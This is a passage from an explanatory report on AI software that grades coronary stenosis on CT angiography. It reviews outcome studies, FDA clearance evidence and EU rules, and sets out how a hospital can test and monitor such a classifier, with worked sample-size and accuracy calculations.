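The improvement is large, but it is measured against a score that uses no scan. Radiologists already report stenosis when they read a CCTA by eye, and AI-measured stenosis alone had an AUC of 0.744. Adding non-calcified plaque raised this only to 0.755. Much of the gain might therefore be available from an ordinary reading, and van Rosendael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the AI with one. They also seem to have chosen the two measurements and calculated the AUC in the same patients, which tends to inflate the AUC.

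Half of the patients with an event had a late stent or bypass, so the software, like *CORA*, may partly have predicted doctors' decisions to perform these procedures. But adding AI also raised the AUC for death or heart attack alone from 0.57 to 0.73, so those decisions can't explain the whole result.

The findings fit those of *Predicting Major Adverse Cardiac Events Using Deep Learning-based Coronary Artery Disease Analysis* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which found that obstructive disease detected by deep learning on CCTA predicted later events in emergency patients. To prevent events, AI measurements would have to lead doctors to an effective treatment that they would not otherwise have chosen. Kim Eagle, an editor quoted in the American College of Cardiology's coverage of *CONFIRM2*, noted that testing this would require a randomised study. Cleerly sponsored the CONFIRM2 registry.

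### Blood-flow estimates at 27 English hospitals

The largest study of patient outcomes, FISH&CHIPS, covers FFR-CT rather than a stenosis classifier. In FFR-CT, made by HeartFlow, a deep-learning program outlines the coronary arteries and a physical simulation then calculates how pressure falls along them. Doctors in the study read the CCTA scans first and sent for analysis only those on which they saw disease that might limit flow. The results therefore do not show whether AI can find a stenosis.

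Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes*, used the staggered introduction of FFR-CT across hospitals to compare 35,688 patients who had a CCTA before their hospital had the service with 54,865 who had one afterwards. Only 7,863 of the later group, about one in seven, had an FFR-CT analysis. National health records provided two years of follow-up. The hazard ratios in the table are adjusted for age and five illnesses.

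| Within two years | Before FFR-CT | After FFR-CT | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.00 (0.93 to 1.08) |
| Death from heart or artery disease | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.96 (0.85 to 1.08) |
| Heart attack | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.18 (1.05 to 1.34) |
| Any ICA | 16.0% | 14.9% | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97) |
| ICA without a stent or bypass | 8.7% | 7.3% | 0.84 (0.80 to 0.88) |
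| Stent or bypass | 7.3% | 7.6% | 1.06 (1.01 to 1.11) |

For every 1,000 patients, 11 fewer had an ICA, and there were 22 fewer non-invasive heart tests, such as stress scans and repeat CTs. Hospitals ordered about 143 FFR-CT analyses per 1,000 patients to achieve this. Those analyses require no extra visit or radiation, but the study did not measure whether the savings covered their cost.

The fall in ICA is plausible and large enough to matter. A hazard ratio of 0.93 implies about 616 fewer patients with an ICA in the later group. If the whole reduction occurred among the 7,863 patients who had FFR-CT, the share of them having an ICA would have fallen from about 43% to 35%. But ICA was already becoming less common in England before FFR-CT arrived, and the later group's follow-up overlapped more with the COVID-19 pandemic. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate these influences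 from the effect of FFR-CT.

The heart attack result is harder to interpret. The rate was significantly higher in the later group after adjustment, but not before adjustment or when the researchers matched similar patients from the two periods. A hazard ratio of 1.18 implies about 107 extra heart attacks in the later group (704 − 704 ÷ 1.18). Patients who had FFR-CT had only 158 heart attacks, so FFR-CT would have had to cause two-thirds of them, which is implausible. The lower end of the interval, 1.05, implies about 34 extra. That many is possible, since stent procedures sometimes cause heart attacks and became slightly more common.

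Fairbairn and colleagues discuss this result and call for longer follow-up, but in their closing paragraph they describe FFR-CT as safe "with no difference in MIs" (heart attacks). Cardiovascular Business' *AI-enabled CCTA evaluations reduce use of invasive imaging exams* omits the heart attack figure. It also reports that HeartFlow did not fund the study, although two co-authors were HeartFlow employees.

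Randomised trials give some support to the fall in ICA. Fairbairn and colleagues cite two, PRECISE and FORECAST (Curzen, Nicholas and colleagues, 2021, *Fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography coronary angiography*), as showing lower rates of ICA than with usual testing. They also warn that computer-aided detection in breast screening did well in trials but brought no benefit in routine use.

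### Trials of other AI tools

Two related trials use AI that does not interpret CCTA scans. *Evaluating AI-Gatekeeper Software in Coronary Artery Stenosis Screening* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) describes a completed Korean trial of software that predicts a stenosis of 50% or more from risk factors, blood tests, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. *Coronary Computed Tomographic Angiography to Optimize the Diagnostic Yield of Invasive Angiography* (Petch, Tabja Bortesi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for the Canadian CarDIA-AI trial, in which AI identifies low-risk patients who could have a CCTA before ICA.

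TRANSFORM comes closer to measuring a health benefit. It compares treatment based on the amount of plaque on a CCTA with treatment based on ordinary risk factors, to see whether the plaque-based group has fewer heart events. It was still under way in March 2026, according to van Rosendael and colleagues. If the plaque-based group does better, the benefit could come from the scan, the AI measurement or the more intensive treatment that follows. To isolate the AI's contribution, a trial would need to give every patient a CCTA and give doctors the AI reading for a randomly chosen half.

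## How a hospital can test a classifier before and after adopting it

No trial has shown whether AI stenosis reading improves patients' health, and the same software can perform differently at different hospitals. A hospital considering such software therefore needs to test it on its own scans. Regulatory clearance does not replace this testing, because a product can be cleared without any test in routine care.

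### What a US clearance shows

About 97% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by August 2024 reached the market through the 510(k) route. The maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale (the predicate), which means that the two have the same intended use and work in comparable ways. The maker does not have to run a prospective study in patients.

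One recent example is Siemens's Syngo.CT Coronary Cockpit, which measures stenosis and plaque on CCTA. In November 2026 the trade press reported its clearance, which dates from 25 June. The public summary from the FDA (2026) names Cleerly's software as the predicate. It compares the two products' features, such as whether each traces centrelines automatically, but not their accuracy on the same scans.

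Siemens tested how well its software traces arteries on 425 scans from five US states and three European countries. It used a random 150 of these, half of them from Siemens scanners, to test how well the software outlines the channel and the vessel wall. The software's stenosis and plaque measurements depend on these outlines. Siemens compared them with experts' outlines of the same scans, but not with a catheter test. The summary does not give the number of hospitals or state whether any also supplied training scans.

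The summary reports a correlation of 0.73 between the software's stenosis measurements and the experts', but no sensitivity or specificity for stenosis. Correlation is unaffected by constant errors, so software that added 20 percentage points to every stenosis would have a correlation of 1 and still classify a 35% narrowing as obstructive. The 95.8% "sensitivity" in the summary is for points along the arteries that the software traced, not for patients with disease. Only 8 of the 150 patients had a CAD-RADS grade of 0, too few to measure how often the software raises false alarms in people with clear arteries.

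*FDA Clears CCTA-Based AI Software for Facilitating Management of Coronary Artery Disease* (Hall, 2026) quotes a Siemens executive who links the software to "longer, healthier lives". This is a marketing claim, and the FDA summary contains no data on treatment decisions or patients' health.

The evidence behind FDA clearances varies considerably. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, the maker of another CCTA plaque product tested it on 117 patients from four sites, again with expert readers as the reference. A third product, described in Innolitics' *AV Cardiac CT*, had only bench testing on stored scans from 80 patients. HeartFlow's FFR-CT took the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device and requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Its evidence included a prospective study of 252 patients at 17 centres, with invasive FFR as the reference. A hospital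 should therefore read the summary for each product, because the label "FDA-cleared" does not show how well a product was tested. In their review of plaque software, Qin and colleagues deliberately did not count clearance summaries as evidence of performance.

### How many cleared devices have clinical evidence

MedTech Dive reports that researchers at the University of North Carolina found no clinical validation data for 226 (43%) of the 521 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to 2022. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505, an explicit statement that there was none for 218, and no information for the other 180. The last two groups make up 44% of the total, which is similar to the North Carolina result. Only 53 devices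 had a study that was clearly prospective, although the records often left out the study design.

Many records also lack basic details. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices, found a sample size for 46.7% and study locations for 18.4%.

Evidence about patients' health is much rarer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to a registered trial. In three of those trials, the main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. These counts are probably too low, because the team relied on links in FDA records, which may omit trials that a company started later. But only 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial, so even if the true number were ten times higher, about 97%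 would have none.

Devices with no reported validation also had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which covered 950 devices, 60 of them recalled. This does not prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls. In Windecker and colleagues' data, 67% of recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with 24% of the others, so some recalls may have had nothing to do with the AI.

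### The European rules

In the European Union, AI medical devices must meet the medical device regulations and also fall under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The high-risk rules were due to apply to these devices from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation also allows the European Commission to limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection.

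The balance between the two sets of rules could change again, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for these products. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's wider proposal. For now, European hospitals may find it harder than American ones to look up the evidence because Europe, as Windecker and colleagues point out, has no dedicated public list of AI devices approved for sale.

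### Setting up a local test

A hospital may want software to help its radiologists decide which patients with chest pain need no further heart test. Before testing the software, the staff should write down the task and the threshold, such as detecting a stenosis of 50% or more in each patient at the manufacturer's standard setting. Otherwise they could later choose the threshold that makes the results look best.

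Next, the staff include every patient scanned from a chosen date onwards, even those with unreadable scans. They can use stored scans if they skip none and the hospital still uses the same scanner and settings. If the maker says the software is unsuitable for patients with stents, the staff can leave those patients out of the accuracy figures but should still report how many there were, because radiologists will have to read those scans without the software.

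The reference standard is the hardest choice. Sending everyone for invasive coronary angiography would expose healthy people to unnecessary risk, while counting only patients who had it anyway would distort both sensitivity and specificity. A practical alternative is to have two experienced radiologists read each scan independently, with a third to settle disagreements. None of them should see the software's result or the original report.

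This kind of test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, so the staff should also score the hospital's original reports against the same panel. If the software detects 69 of 73 patients with a stenosis, the hospital needs to know whether its radiologists had detected 60 or 72. For patients who had ICA, the staff can use the ICA results to check the panel's readings.

The staff then run the software as the hospital would use it, with the same version and settings and only the human help that comes with the product. They run it silently, so the doctors treating the patients don't see the results. Seeing them could influence the doctors' reports and their decisions about further tests.

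Running the software silently raises an ethical problem when it flags a severe narrowing that the original report does not mention. The plan should name a doctor outside the panel who reviews such cases promptly and contacts the patient's doctor if the finding looks real. The panel doesn't learn of these reviews, so they can't affect its scores.

### Counting failures and making the decision

Some scans will produce no result. The table shows a hypothetical test of 365 patients, 73 of whom have a stenosis.

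| | Stenosis | No stenosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 65 | 42 | 107 |
| Software negative | 3 | 240 | 243 |
| No result | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 73 | 292 | 365 |

The 15 failures make a large difference to the sensitivity.

| How the failures count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 65 ÷ 68 = 96% | 240 ÷ 282 = 85% |
| As positive | 70 ÷ 73 = 96% | 240 ÷ 292 = 82% |
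| As errors | 65 ÷ 73 = 89% | 240 ÷ 292 = 82% |

Counting failures as positive is reasonable if every failed scan leads to another test. If staff could mistake a missing result for a normal one, the five failures in diseased patients should count as missed disease. Either way, the hospital should report the number of failures separately.

If the software gives probabilities, the staff should also check its calibration. Of 40 patients with a predicted risk of about 25%, for example, roughly 10 should have a stenosis. If the software gives a percentage stenosis instead, the staff can subtract the panel's estimate from the software's for each patient. An average difference far from zero means that the software tends to overestimate or underestimate stenosis, an error that correlation does not measure.

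The hospital should report results separately for women, patients with heavy calcium, patients with fast heart rates and each scanner. These groups will be small. If 25 of the 73 patients with a stenosis are women and the software detects the stenosis in 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in women runs from 80% to almost 100%. A local test can therefore reveal a very large gap between groups but not a moderate one.

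The staff should set the rule for adoption before anyone sees the results. The hospital might require that the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity be at least 85%, that specificity be no worse than in the original reports, and that no more than 5% of scans fail. In the hypothetical test, 4% of scans failed. The lower end for sensitivity is 88% if failures count as positive and 80% if they count as missed disease. The software could meet the rule under the first count but not the second, so the rule has to specify how to count failed scans.

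### How many patients the test needs

The number of diseased patients needed to estimate sensitivity is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²,

where p is the expected sensitivity and m is the acceptable margin of error. For a sensitivity near 95% and a margin of 5 percentage points,

n = 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.05² = 73.

To include 73 patients with a stenosis, the hospital would need about 73 ÷ 0.20 = 365 patients at a prevalence of 20%, or 730 at 10%. The group of 365 would include 292 patients without a stenosis, which is enough to estimate a specificity of 80% to within 5 percentage points.

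The formula slightly underestimates the uncertainty because it assumes equal margins on both sides, and sensitivity can't exceed 100%. If the software detects 69 of 73 diseased patients, a more exact 95% confidence interval runs from 87% to 98%. A hospital that wants the lower end to reach 90% needs about 140 patients with a stenosis, or 700 in all. The number of diseased patients also varies by chance, and a group of 365 could easily include from 58 to 88. It is safer to keep enrolling until the panel has found 73 patients with a stenosis.

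A test of 50 patients is much cheaper, but at the same prevalence only 10 of them would have a stenosis.

| Result in 50 patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| Detects 10 of 10 patients with a stenosis | Sensitivity 69% to 100% |
| Detects 7 of 10 patients with a stenosis | Sensitivity 35% to 93% |
| Clears 32 of 40 patients without one | Specificity 64% to 91% |
| Gives a result for all 50 scans | Completion rate 93% to 100% |

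Software that misses a quarter of all stenoses would still detect disease in all 10 of the diseased patients about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so a perfect score can't rule out a miss rate that high. But if the software detects only 7 of the 10, a true sensitivity of 95% is very unlikely.

A small test is therefore better at rejecting poor software than at approving good software. It would quickly expose frequent failures to trace the arteries, like those in *An Automated Framework*. A hospital could test the software on 50 scans first and continue to 365 only if it finds no serious problems.

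### What a report of the test must contain

Two guidelines list what researchers should report. STARD-AI (Sounderajah and colleagues, 2025) is for diagnostic accuracy studies that involve AI. It calls for a description of where the data came from, how the researchers selected and prepared the data, and how the AI system worked. Like the earlier STARD guideline, it also covers the cut-off, whether the researchers set it in advance, how they handled unclear or missing results, what the readers knew, and how many patients remained at each stage. The results should include a full table of test results against the reference standard, with confidence intervals for the accuracy figures.

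Collins and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, in 2024. It is the better fit when software predicts a probability, such as the chance of a heart attack. A study that follows it should report the reasons for its sample size, how it handled missing data, calibration as well as AUC, and any assessment of performance in different groups of patients.

Hospitals can use both lists to decide what to ask a vendor. For instance, Siemens's summary for Coronary Cockpit omits the number of hospitals and a table of positive and negative results, which a buyer could request. A complete report can still describe a badly designed study, so a hospital also needs a tool such as PROBAST+AI to judge the risk of bias.

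### Monitoring after adoption

After adoption, the hospital should log the software version, scanner, reconstruction kernel, tube voltage and contrast dye for every scan. It should also record whether the software produced a result, its exact score or percentage stenosis, the radiologist's final grade and the results of any later tests. Mihalcioiu and colleagues report that a 2025 consensus from the American College of Cardiology recommends that vendors report the relevant settings for each examination, so that doctors can compare a patient's scans over time.

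A hospital can monitor some warning signs without a reference standard. In the hypothetical test, 31% of completed scans were positive. With 120 completed scans a month, the monthly share should usually stay between 22% and 39%. About one month in 20 will fall outside that range by chance, and a change in the kind of patients doctors refer could have the same effect. An unusual month is therefore a reason to investigate, as is a rise in failures or in the number of results that radiologists overrule.

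Monthly figures are too noisy to reveal small changes. Denzinger and colleagues found that sharper reconstruction kernels moved the average score by up to 0.10 of a CAD-RADS grade. If scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1.5 grades, the average score of 120 patients has a margin of error of 0.27, which would hide such a shift. The hospital should therefore run a new test whenever it knows something has changed.

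| Change | New test |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction method or kernel | Reconstruct the same raw scan data both ways and compare the results |
| Software version | Run the old and new versions on the scans from the first test |
| Scanner, tube voltage or contrast dye | Test new consecutive patients |
| Kind of patient, such as emergency cases | Test new consecutive patients from that group |

Comparing two reconstructions of the same patients' scans takes far fewer scans than comparing different patients. In Denzinger and colleagues' experiment, changing the reconstruction typically moved a patient's score by 0.23 of a grade. With 50 patients reconstructed both ways, the margin of error for the average change would be about 0.06, small enough to detect a shift of 0.10. Staff have to save the raw data before the change, because hospitals often keep only the finished images.

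A hospital can easily overlook a change in tube voltage or dye because the scanner stays the same. Mihalcioiu and colleagues explain that a lower voltage or a higher concentration of dye makes plaque look brighter. Software that identifies fatty plaque, the darkest kind, by a fixed brightness cutoff will then measure less of it, even if the artery hasn't changed.

Software can also change without a new clearance. For Coronary Cockpit, the FDA approved a plan that lets Siemens retrain the outlining algorithm on more data and adjust its settings, as long as the new version passes the company's tests. Siemens will announce such changes in release notes and through customer service. A hospital should ask for a contract that gives it advance notice and enough time to run its own test before the update. It should also keep its test scans and the panel's answers away from the maker, because the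 scans would no longer be a fair test of a model trained on them.

Recalls are another reason to monitor new products closely. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 43% occurred within a year of clearance, and 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors.

### Finding missed disease

The next test usually reveals a false positive by showing no obstructive stenosis. Missed disease is harder to find because patients with a negative result usually have no further test.

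Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have a stenosis. If its readings with the software have a sensitivity of 95%, it will find 190 of the 200 and miss 10. If one in 20 of the missed patients has a heart attack within a year, the hospital will see about one such case every two years. A long period without a known miss is therefore very weak evidence that the software is safe.

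A better method is to have experts reread a random sample of negative scans. In this example, 690 patients have a negative result, made up of the 10 missed patients and 680 without a stenosis. If experts reread 200 of these scans and find 3 missed stenoses, the estimated number of misses is

690 × 3 ÷ 200 = about 10,

and the estimated sensitivity is 190 ÷ (190 + 10) = 95%. The uncertainty is still considerable, since 3 in 200 is compatible with anywhere from 2 to 30 misses in the full group, or a sensitivity of 86% to 99%. Repeating the exercise each year would narrow that range if nothing else changes.

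The experts should not see the software's result or the first report, and the staff should mix in some positive scans so that the experts don't expect every scan to be normal. The radiologists' routine reports can't replace this check, because radiologists who work with the software may make the same mistakes as it does.

The hospital can also search its records for patients with negative results who later had ICA, a heart attack or a hospital stay for chest pain. National records are better when available, as they were for Fairbairn and colleagues, because patients may go to another hospital. An expert then has to review the original scan in each case. A later heart attack does not prove that the software missed an obstructive stenosis, because heart attacks also happen without one.
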